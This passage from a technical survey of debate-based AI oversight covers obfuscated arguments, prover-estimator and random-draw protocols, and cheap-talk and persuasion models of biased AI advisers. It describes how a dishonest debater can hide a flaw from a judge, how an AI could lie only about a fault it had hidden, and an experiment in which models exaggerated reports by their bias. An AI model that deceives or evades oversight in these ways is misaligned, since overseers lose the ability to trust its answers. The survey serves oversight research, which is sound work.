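In recursive debate, Bob has to know which part of an argument to dispute. In the experiments with human debaters that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, a dishonest debater could often make arguments that kept an opponent from knowing this. The last section described one of these obfuscated arguments, about water squirting from a pipe. *Debate update* also gives a general recipe for making them.

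Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks another statement, *A*, that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So if *A* is true, Alice's "if" statement is false, and if *A* is false, her claim that *A* is true is false. Exactly one of her two claims is false, and nobody knows which. She can defend each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false.

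Bob knows that *F* is false, so he knows that the argument has a flaw. But each small claim looks fine, and as far as he can tell, each has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. If he has to follow one line of dispute to the end, he has the same chance of finding the flaw, and Alice wins if he misses it. The invoice dispute also came down to one error after ten rounds of halving, but there Bob could find the error by adding.

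A verdict reached this way is almost uninformative. Even if true claims always won, someone who gave a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that only to 50.02% after it won.

The judge could instead distrust long arguments even when nobody has found a flaw in them. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat a sound argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain an error, and almost any step the judge checks is right. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments about physics, which ran to about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. At the end of a line of dispute, the debaters' probabilities were at most about four percentage points apart (nearly 100% against 96%), and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side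 with the honest debater.

A cleaner example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers chose because its factors are extremely hard to find, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. Alice can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. If Bob reliably knew which claim to dispute, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find, so Bob's failure to produce one means little. A similar explanation is harder to give in physics, where an expert may sense from experience that an argument approaches a problem in a messy way but be unable to justify that to a layperson.

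*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. For example, Bob could multiply two large primes that he chose and ask Alice whether the product has a factor below some number. If she can't tell, she had no basis for her claims about RSA-2048. According to the essay, this approach works for some problems and fails for others.

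Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. This reduces the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random checks. Later protocols develop the idea of robust arguments.

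### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) responded in *Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits each claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw in Alice's argument, Bob now wins, whereas Alice would have won under the older rules.

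A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The more his estimate agrees with Alice's answer, the better her chance of a small starting reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob estimates the smaller claims. These estimates imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
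4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and he loses it. If it differs in the opposite direction, she loses and he gains.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2 for higher stakes. In the final round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice and Bob settle up according to how far Bob's estimate was from that verdict.

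In the earlier argument with one flaw among 1,024 small claims, Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0. When Alice splits the argument in half, he says that exactly one half is wrong and gives each a 50% chance of being sound. He gives each quarter 75%, and so on up to 99.9% for a single claim. His new estimates always imply his old ones, so Alice gains nothing by splitting. At the end, she can say that 99.9% is too low. She is right in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and earns 1/1,024 of a point each time. In the remaining debate, the judge finds that the claim is false, and she loses 1,023/1,024 of a point. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never knew where the flaw was.

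Now suppose the argument is sound, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice knows that every small claim is true, so she gains 1/1,024 of a point every time. This gain is so small that it would take on the order of a thousand debates to distinguish her from a liar.

An honest Alice can do much better if her argument doesn't depend on every detail. Suppose she claims that most of 99 studies found that a drug works, and 66 of them did. Her claim fails only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is at most 66 × 1% / 17, or about 4%, even if their errors are linked. If only 50 studies supported her, a single error would overturn her claim, and the chance of that could be as high as 50%.

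An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has a probability of error of at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each smaller claim has a probability of error of at most *ε*. In the example, *ρ* is about 4 when there are 66 supporting studies, and 50 when there are only 50. If every claim is essential, as in a mathematical proof, *ρ* is the number of claims.

The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and co-wrote the corrected version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The corrected version gives one guarantee for honest provers and another against dishonest ones. If Alice is honest, can answer every claim she relies on and has a stable argument, she earns at least 1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels of splitting.

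The guarantee against dishonest provers does not require stability. For any Alice, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can limit her average reward to her share of correct answers times 1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1), plus a small margin. If Alice is right on 60% of questions, she earns at most 60% of the amount guaranteed to an honest prover, plus the margin. Without stability, the protocol may reject true claims, but Alice still can't win on average with a false argument.

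Bob's extra computing power grows at least eightfold with each additional claim in a split, so each split can contain only a few claims. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by starting with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. These corrections use the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to find his strategy or whether training would produce it.

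The stability condition excludes most mathematical proofs, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, which checks proofs automatically, and debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### Drawing a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice splits that one next. At the end, the judge checks a single claim, and Alice loses if her answer about it is wrong.

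If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't really support it, so checking one of them at random finds a false claim at least about 26% of the time. If she says that 50 support her, only one of those claims may be false. Instead of checking all 50, Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to a single false claim.

For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. He assigns weights to the smaller claims so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is the sensitivity. He then draws each claim with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, each of the 66 studies has a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 3.9. This measure is equivalent to *ρ* in prover-estimator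 debate.

Suppose an argument has three levels, with 99 claims in each split and a sensitivity of 4. To check everything, the judge would have to check 99³, or 970,299, final claims. With random draws, if the conclusion is false, the judge reaches a false final claim at least once in 4³, or 64, debates on average. About 300 debates would give the judge a 99% chance of finding one.

The method saves no work on the obfuscated argument with 1,024 small claims. Each split into two has a sensitivity of 2, so over ten levels Bob's chance of reaching the flaw is again 1 in 1,024. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. If an argument has *d* levels, a sensitivity of *ρ* at every split and no repeated final questions, reliable checking takes on the order of *ρ* to the power *d* human judgements, including those that Bob predicts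 for himself. The paper calls the protocol instance-optimal because it matches this limit for each individual argument.

In the invoice dispute, Bob had to know which half was wrong, but here he only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the smaller claims. Two copies of one model could therefore play both roles, even though they would know the same things and make the same mistakes. Random draws can uncover an error that both copies share, as long as the judge gets the final claim right.

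If Bob only makes random checks, the judge may not need him. Chen and colleagues show how a judge can question a single AI instead, provided the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The AI first commits to its full record of judgements by sending a checksum, a short code calculated from the record, and the judge then checks a few entries. In the least demanding version, a result that can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgements takes on the order of 100 checks. Chen and colleagues consider this more realistic than debate, which assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful.

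However, their method requires the computation to be fully specified in advance, while in debate Alice can decide how to split a claim as she goes. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan also proved that no such method with a single AI can work for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge would have to check them all. An opponent therefore helps most when one error could overturn the result and the opponent can find it.

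### What the guarantees ask of real debaters

| Protocol | What an honest Bob must do | When honesty is the best strategy | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate (2018) | Find the false part, with unlimited computing power | Whatever the opponent does | Every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Find the false step in a fully written argument | Whatever the opponent does | Every question |
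| Prover-estimator debate | Give estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth | When Alice commits first and Bob adapts to her | On average |
| Random draws (2026) | Measure sensitivity and draw a claim | Whatever the opponent does | Every question |

A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. Driving on the right isn't dominant, because it is best only if other drivers do the same. When honesty is dominant, a debater can learn to be honest without predicting its opponent, and it has no reason to become dishonest if the opponent changes tactics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this makes training much more stable.

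Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Alice, the prover, leads because an honest prover with a stable argument does well against any Bob. Bob's estimates have to suit a particular Alice, so he follows. If she learns a new way of obfuscating, his old estimates may no longer be good enough, so he would have to keep adapting to her during training.

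The theorem about this equilibrium also requires nearly perfect play. Suppose arguments have three levels, *ρ* is 4, and a developer wants more than 95% of answers to be right. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, and the theorem then applies only if neither debater could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing strategy. The arguments must also be stable, and Alice must be able to answer every claim in them, on all but about 0.004% of questions.

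Even then, the guarantee covers only average accuracy over many questions. An AI system that lied only when asked about a fault it had hidden could still be right more than 95% of the time, if such questions were rare. The protocol with random draws gives a guarantee for each question, so a judge who is worried about one answer can repeat the debate on it until a false claim would almost certainly have lost.

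All four protocols assume that Bob wants to expose Alice's errors, which may not hold if both debaters gain from hiding a flaw. They also rely on the judge, or the human raters, to be right about the final claim. In the invoice dispute, the judge decides by checking a single invoice, so if the judge tends to misread a certain clerk's handwriting, Alice can put the whole $100 error on an invoice by that clerk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly-efficient debate left open whether debate can cope with a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions.

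## Advisers with biases of their own

The debaters in the protocols above have winning as their only objective. Other AI systems may have objectives that depend on what the judge does after the verdict. Suppose a developer earns a commission on sales and trains a shopping assistant both to find products that customers keep and to get customers to spend more. A faulty laptop is a bad purchase under both the assistant's objective and the customer's, but the two objectives conflict over the extended warranty. Objectives that agree on some outcomes and conflict on others are partly divergent. They lie between full agreement and the opposition of a zero-sum game.

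Economists have studied advisers like this since the early 1980s, with lobbyists, lawyers and salespeople in mind. Their conclusions depend on what the adviser can do with its information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two kinds, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In cheap talk, a drug company can tell a regulator anything at no cost, and the regulator can't check it. In verifiable disclosure, the company can withhold a trial report but can't alter it. Kovařík and Carey's feature debates are of this second kind. Later work studies committed persuasion, also called Bayesian persuasion, in which the company decides what to test and what to publish before it knows the results, and can't change those decisions afterwards.

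### What one adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. Suppose a town council must decide what share of its budget to spend on flood defences. The council considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely to be the best share, *ω*. An engineer knows *ω*, but wants the council to spend *ω* + 0.12. If the council spends a share *a*, it loses (*a* − *ω*)² and the engineer loses (*a* − *ω* − 0.12)².

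The 0.12 is the engineer's bias, *b*. If *b* were 0, the two would want the same thing. If *b* were very large, the engineer would want more spending almost regardless of the flood risk. Two advisers with very large biases in opposite directions would have nearly the same incentives as debaters in a zero-sum game.

The engineer cannot credibly state the exact share. If the council took the figure at face value, the engineer would say 0.62 when the best share was 0.50. If the council learned to subtract 0.12, the engineer would say 0.74 instead. Whatever code the engineer and council use, the engineer would rather send the message for a share 0.12 higher than the best one.

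A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the engineer says only whether the best share is below or above 0.26. The council then spends the midpoint of the stated range, either 0.13 or 0.63. If the best share is 0.25, the engineer wants 0.37, which is closer to 0.13, and so says "below". If it is 0.27, the engineer wants 0.39, which is closer to 0.63, and so says "above". A dividing line at 0.5 would fail. The council would then spend 0.25 or 0.75, and if the best share were 0.45, the engineer would want 0.57, which is closer to 0.75, and would say "above".

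The engineer can't credibly divide the range into more than two intervals. At the boundary between two intervals, the engineer's ideal must lie halfway between the council's two responses, which requires the upper interval to be 4*b* longer than the lower one. Here 4*b* is 0.48, so three intervals would have a total length of more than 1.44, but the whole range has length 1. In general, *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. An engineer with a bias of 0.01 can use up to seven intervals, while one with a bias of 0.25 or more can say nothing credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions.

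The engineer's message is still informative. Hearing "above 0.26" should raise the council's belief that the best share is over one half from 50% to about 68%, and hearing "below 0.26" should reduce it to zero. The council's average loss falls from 0.083 without advice to 0.035. The engineer's average loss is 0.050, but it would be only 0.014 if the council knew the exact share, so the engineer would gain from promising to report it if anyone could enforce the promise. The two may not manage even two intervals, because it is also an equilibrium for the engineer to send messages unrelated to the share and for the council to ignore them.

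### Language models in the adviser's role

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put language models in the engineer's position. They told each model its bias, both sides' payoffs and a number between 0 and 1, and asked it for a single message. One wording of the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, another stressed honesty, and a third was neutral. They tried five biases, with 200 numbers for each combination of model, bias and wording. They replaced the judge with a statistical program that estimated the number from each message after learning from the model's other messages.

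The researchers planned the study with four models and 12,000 messages. They later added more wordings and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, bringing the total to 39,569 messages. The table gives information on a scale from 0, when messages reveal nothing, to 1, when they show which twentieth of the range the number is in. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

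| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than it allows. They typically reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The program learned to subtract the bias, so exaggerating didn't benefit the models. A judge who didn't know about the bias would have been misled every time. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, though they reveal less when interests diverge.

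The researchers then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The reasoning models named the correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have memorized the formula, which is standard and probably in their training data. As a check, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%.

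The original analysis missed the reasoning models' ability because the program read a message such as "Interval 7" as the number 7. At a bias of 0.01, it classified GPT-5.5 as using two intervals, although 80% of the model's messages gave the correct seven-interval division. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error by checking the text of the messages.

The hint made the models' own results worse in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A program that learns what a model's messages usually mean can correct for a constant exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, a model that exaggerates by that amount therefore loses only 0.0144 on average, compared with 0.0496 if it uses the two intervals. Revealing everything was therefore both the most informative choice and the one with the smallest loss for the model. The experiment doesn't show what the same models would do if vague messages gave them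 a smaller loss.

### A second adviser on the same question

Suppose the council also asks a builder, who knows the best share and, like the engineer, wants the council to spend more. If the two advisers report separately, the council can act on the lower figure. As long as the builder tells the truth, the engineer gains nothing by exaggerating and loses by understating, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium.

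Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that this arrangement breaks down if the advisers have even a tiny chance of being mistaken. Suppose the best share is 0.50 and the builder might report 0.80 by mistake. The engineer should then say 0.62, because the exaggeration does the engineer no harm if the builder is right and helps if the builder's figure is too high. The two could also agree beforehand to inflate their figures.

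In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always better if they are biased in opposite directions.

A simple version with separate reports shows why opposite biases help. An accountant who wants the council to spend 0.12 less than the best share replaces the builder. The engineer now says whether the best share is above 0.17, and the accountant says whether it is below 0.83. The council learns which of three ranges the share is in and spends 0.09, 0.50 or 0.91. At the lower boundary the engineer wants about 0.29, halfway between 0.09 and 0.50, and so has no reason to lie. The same is true of the accountant at the upper boundary. The council's average loss falls from 0.035 to 0.024. An adviser who wants more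 spending is most believable when recommending very little, so the engineer gives the council detail about low shares and the accountant gives it detail about high ones.

The council can sometimes learn the exact share from separate reports, but only by threatening to respond to disagreement with a share that neither adviser recommended. Suppose the engineer says 0.62 and the accountant says 0.50. One of them is lying, but the council can't tell which. To make sure that neither could gain from such a lie, it must spend 0.38 or less, or 0.74 or more. Battaglini shows that suitable threats exist whenever the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible answers. But a council that spent 0.38 would have to believe something that neither report supports. Once honest mistakes are possible, disagreement no longer proves that anyone lied, and truthful reporting stops being an equilibrium.

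Krishna and Morgan found that extending the exchange to allow rebuttals is another way to learn everything from experts with opposite biases. Their result supports debate even when the experts' interests aren't completely opposed.

### Two advisers on a question with two dimensions

Many decisions involve more than one consideration. When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, it had to weigh health and the environment against jobs. Environmental groups presented evidence almost entirely about health and the environment, and the car industry almost entirely about jobs. Battaglini uses this case to introduce a result about cheap talk, which is that a judge can learn the whole answer to a two-dimensional question from two advisers whose biases point in different directions.

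In the simplest case, each adviser is biased on only one dimension. The judge asks each adviser about the dimension on which it is unbiased, and acts on both answers. Neither adviser can affect the part of the decision on which it disagrees with the judge, so neither has a reason to lie.

The method also works when both advisers are biased on the same dimension, if the judge chooses the questions carefully. Suppose the best budget for a city is $10 million for roads and $6 million for buses. A contractor wants $2 million more for roads and has no bias about buses. A transport union wants $1 million more for each. The city proceeds as follows:

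1. It asks the union how much to spend on roads.
2. It asks the contractor how much to spend on roads and buses together.
3. It spends the union's figure on roads and the rest of the contractor's total on buses.

If the union truthfully says $10 million, the contractor's answer affects only the bus budget. The contractor agrees with the city that buses should get $6 million, so its best answer is the true total, $16 million.

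If the contractor truthfully says $16 million, the union can only move money between roads and buses. Its ideal is $11 million for roads and $7 million for buses. If it names a road budget of *r*, the outcome differs from its ideal by *r* − 11 on roads and by (16 − *r*) − 7, or 9 − *r*, on buses. The sum of their squares is smallest when *r* is 10, so the union also tells the truth.

An adviser's bias can be drawn as an arrow from the judge's ideal outcome to the adviser's. If the outcome can move only along the line through the judge's ideal at right angles to that arrow, the point nearest the adviser's ideal is the judge's ideal. The judge therefore words the questions so that each adviser's answer moves the outcome only along that adviser's line. As long as the two arrows don't lie on the same line, the two answers determine a single outcome. If the union wanted extra money only for roads,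 its arrow would lie on the same line as the contractor's, and the method would fail.

The length of the arrows doesn't matter. In the published version, Battaglini (2002) states that full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. In the one-dimensional model, by contrast, a single adviser can convey less information when its bias is larger. The method needs no threats, since any pair of answers describes a possible budget, and a small chance of honest mistakes doesn't change what the advisers should say. With squared losses, as here, a secret agreement between the advisers would not hold. The contractor and the union would both prefer, say, $11 million for roads and $6.5 million for buses, but if the union inflated the road figure as agreed, the contractor would do better to report a lower total than it had promised.

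The guarantee requires the judge to know the direction of each adviser's bias in order to choose the questions. This is difficult with AI systems, because people usually have to infer their objectives from their behaviour. A related requirement for a larger group of AI systems is that some weighted average of their objectives is close to the judge's. Battaglini's advisers also know the truth, apart from rare mistakes. When advisers differ in what they know, their information matters as well as their bias. Park and Squintani (2024) studied a leader who can consult a closely aligned adviser with poor information, a more biased one with better or more independent information, or both. They found that making the biased adviser more biased can lead the leader to stop consulting the aligned one.

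Limits on the possible answers also cause problems. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the left-wing analyst's report would determine military spending and the right-wing analyst's would determine education spending. Suppose the left-wing analyst truthfully recommends 30% for the military and the right-wing analyst asks for 80% for education. The total is 110%, so someone has lied. The policymaker needs a response that rewards neither analyst for causing the contradiction.

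Such a response exists if the biases are small compared with the range of possible budgets. If they are large, it exists only if they point in similar directions, in a sense that depends on the shape of that range. Ambrus and Takahashi consider a stricter standard, which requires the policymaker's response to change gradually when reports differ slightly. Under that standard, if the range is two-dimensional and has a smooth edge, advisers whose biases point in different directions cannot fully reveal what they know, however small the biases are. Under mild conditions, they can still tell the policymaker something useful, however large their biases are, unless the biases are exactly opposite.

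### Evidence that advisers can hide but not forge

When advisers can't forge evidence, one biased adviser may be enough for a judge to learn the truth. Suppose a seller has an official report that grades a used car from 1 to 10, and can hide the report but not change it. If only sellers of cars graded 6 or higher showed their reports, a buyer would assume a hidden grade was about 3. A seller with a 5 would then show the report. That would lower the buyer's estimate of the grades still hidden, so a seller with a 4 would show the report too. In the end, only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the report.

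This reasoning requires a buyer who knows that the report exists and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the buyer knows these things, and is not generally enough to protect a buyer who doesn't. Suppose two dealers sell cars with the same hidden fault to a buyer who has never heard of it. Neither will mention the fault, so having a second dealer doesn't help. A dealer in a different make who had evidence of the fault would gladly show it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and scepticism. In other settings, the decision maker may need both competition and scepticism.

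In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers how to pay people to look for it. Its model assumes that the decision maker can't write a contract based on the evidence itself, so pay has to depend on the decision (as explained in *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003). A single investigator then has little reason to look at both sides, because evidence for one side cancels out evidence for the other.

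Suppose a city can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to widen it succeeds half the time, and so does a search for reasons to narrow it. An investigator who makes only one search changes the decision 50% of the time. An investigator who makes both finds reasons only to widen the road 25% of the time and reasons only to narrow it 25% of the time. The rest of the time, the investigator finds both or neither, and the road stays as it is. The second search therefore doesn't make a change more likely. If the city paid the investigator more for one of the two changes, the investigator would search only for reasons to make that change.

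The city can instead hire two advocates and pay each of them only if it decides their way. An advocate who searches wins 25% of the time, so a prize worth four times the cost of a search covers that cost on average. A debater's reward for winning is such a prize. This is a reason to use debaters even if a neutral AI system could do both searches, as long as the developer can reward that system only for the judge's decision.

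The advantage is smaller when the search takes time. Beniers and colleagues divided the search into two periods. If one advocate finds evidence in the first period, the other can at best restore the status quo, and has no reason to keep searching unless he is also paid for that outcome. But the status quo is also the result when nobody finds anything, so an advocate can then earn money for doing nothing. Having the advocates search in turn reduces these wasted payments, because the decision maker can base the second advocate's pay on what the first one found, but the process then takes longer or produces less evidence. The model assumes that the advocates cannot hide what they find.

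### When advisers commit to a rule in advance

An adviser who fixes a rule in advance can mislead without lying or hiding anything. Suppose 30 of every 100 new drugs work, and a regulator approves any drug with at least a 50% chance of working. A company designs a public test that passes all 30 working drugs and 30 of the 70 others. Half of the drugs that pass work, so the regulator approves all 60. The regulator knows how the test was designed and still approves twice as many drugs as it would with perfect information.

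In practice, a company might have no way to bind itself like this. Kamenica (2019) notes that the same results hold if the company publicly chooses how much to find out and can then hide its findings but not falsify them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is a better model of today's AI advisers, because they usually give advice after seeing the facts and cannot bind themselves to a rule that outsiders can verify.

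A rival who wants the regulator to reject the drugs can defeat the company's test by adding a test that identifies just one of the 30 working drugs with certainty. Of the 59 other drugs that passed, only 29 work, which is just under half, so the regulator rejects all 59. The company would respond with a more informative test, and the rival would respond to that. Neither can take back information that the other has supplied, so the process stops only when the regulator knows which drugs work. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) studied this kind of competition in the laboratory. Two senders revealed more than one did, and the receiver earned more, but the two senders did not reveal everything.

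*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition does not always lead senders to reveal more, and that its effect depends on which signals, such as tests, each sender can use. Competition always reveals at least as much as collusion if each sender can, alone, bring about any outcome more informative than the one the others' signals produce. If this condition fails, competition reveals less for some sender preferences. The same condition determines whether adding senders, or making their interests less aligned, always increases the information revealed.

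Suppose a buyer needs to know whether a bolt fits a hole. The bolt and the hole are each equally likely to be 8 or 10 millimetres wide, and the bolt fits only if the widths match. One supplier can measure the bolt and another can measure the hole. Both would profit if the buyer knew the answer, but either measurement alone leaves the chance of a fit at 50%. A supplier therefore gains nothing by publishing if the other stays silent. Silence by both is an equilibrium, even though publishing both measurements would give the buyer the answer. Obfuscated arguments break the condition in a different way, because the opponent cannot supply evidence of where the flaw is.

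## How varied the debaters' objectives must be

The results in the last section suggest that a judge learns more from advisers with opposed biases than from advisers biased in the same direction. They don't show how much opposition is enough when the advisers also share some of the judge's aims. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose the condition that some weighted average of the advisers' objectives be close to the judge's own. When this holds, the judge does nearly as well as with an adviser that wants exactly what the judge wants, even if every available adviser is badly biased.

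Their main example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug makers. Each system favours treatments that help the patient, but also favours its sponsor's drug. The game extends committed persuasion from single messages to whole conversations:

1. Each drug maker fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its AI system will reply at any point in a conversation. Training a model and releasing it is a commitment of this kind.
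2. The doctor learns all the rules, then decides how to question the systems and how to act on their answers.
3. A patient arrives. The doctor observes some facts about the case and the AI systems observe others, the same ones for every system.
4. The doctor talks to each system separately for a fixed number of rounds. The doctor can show one system's answer to another and ask for criticism.
5. The doctor chooses a treatment. Everyone's payoff depends on that treatment and on the patient's true condition.

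In the 2018 debate game, a debater's reward depends on whom the judge names as the winner. Here nobody names a winner, and the advisers care about what the doctor does.

### The convex-hull condition

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the doctor of treatment *a* when the patient's condition is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value to adviser *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds with error *ε* if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every treatment and every condition

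|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

The convex-hull condition is named after the convex hull of a set of objectives, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition includes a constant because adding the same amount to every outcome changes nobody's preferences. The doctor doesn't have to know the weights or average anyone's advice. Battaglini's method, by contrast, works only if the judge knows the direction of each adviser's bias.

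Suppose one company makes drug A and another makes drug B. Each company values a treatment as the doctor does, but adds 0.2 for its own drug and subtracts 0.2 for its rival's. Averaging the two objectives equally cancels the biases and leaves exactly the doctor's objective, so *ε* is 0.

Now suppose each company also gains 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes either drug instead of none. Averaging the companies' objectives equally cancels their rivalry but not this shared interest, so the average favours both drugs by 0.2 over not prescribing. The best choice of *c* splits the difference, so that the average overrates prescribing by 0.1 and underrates not prescribing by 0.1. Other weights do no better, so *ε* is 0.1.

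The advisers can care much less about patients than about sales. If each company gave the patient's health only a tenth of the weight that the doctor does, the weights could add up to 10 instead of 1, and the result below would still hold. But any bias that didn't cancel would be multiplied by ten.

The debaters must still care about the right answer to some extent. Two debaters who care only about winning fail the condition completely, because any weighted average of their objectives depends only on which answer the judge picks, not on which is true. The smallest possible *ε* is then 0.5, and the guarantee allows the judge to lose everything. For such debaters, the case for honesty must rest on the earlier sections' arguments about refutation and evidence.

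### Why some adviser gains from candour

Suppose the two companies no longer have a common interest in prescribing. Each patient is equally likely to do better on A or on B, and the right drug is worth 0.7 and the wrong one 0.5. If neither AI system says anything useful, the doctor might prescribe A to everyone. The table compares this with what happens if one system starts to reveal everything it knows.

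| | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems uninformative | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One system fully candid | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Candour lowers the payoff to the maker of A by 0.1 and raises the payoff to the maker of B by 0.3. The average change is 0.1, which equals the doctor's gain because the companies' biases cancel in the average. So if candour would help the doctor, it must also help at least one of the companies. That company will switch to candour, so silence is not an equilibrium.

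The general proof has the same form. Let *E* be the doctor's average payoff in some equilibrium, and let *E*ᵢ be adviser *i*'s. Let *D* and *D*ᵢ be the same two payoffs if one adviser switched to the conversation rule that helps the doctor most.

1. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching, so *D*ᵢ ≤ *E*ᵢ for every adviser.
2. Multiplying each inequality by that adviser's weight and adding them up shows that the weighted average of the *D*ᵢ is no greater than the weighted average of the *E*ᵢ.
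3. By the convex-hull condition, the first average is at least *D* − *c* − *ε* and the second is at most *E* − *c* + *ε*.
4. Therefore *D* − *c* − *ε* ≤ *E* − *c* + *ε*, and so *E* ≥ *D* − 2*ε*.

*D* is at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide, because the doctor could ignore everyone except the candid system. So in every equilibrium, the doctor loses at most 2*ε* compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. When the companies share a bias of 0.2 towards prescribing, 2*ε* is 0.2, the full shared bias. If the doctor's payoff were 1 for the right treatment and 0 for the wrong one, and a perfectly aligned adviser would lead to the right treatment 95% of the time, the doctor would be guaranteed to choose the right treatment at least 75% of the time.

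The third step assumes that the outcome is the same whichever adviser switches. This is true if a candid adviser can lead the doctor to the treatment that is best given everything the doctor and the advisers know, since the doctor will then prescribe it no matter who explained it. It may be false if the conversation is too short for the adviser to do this.

The theorem is valuable because it covers every equilibrium. Revealing everything is an equilibrium even for two advisers with the same bias, since neither can change what the doctor learns by changing strategy alone. The convex-hull condition rules out other, much worse equilibria.

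### Advisers who ignore each other

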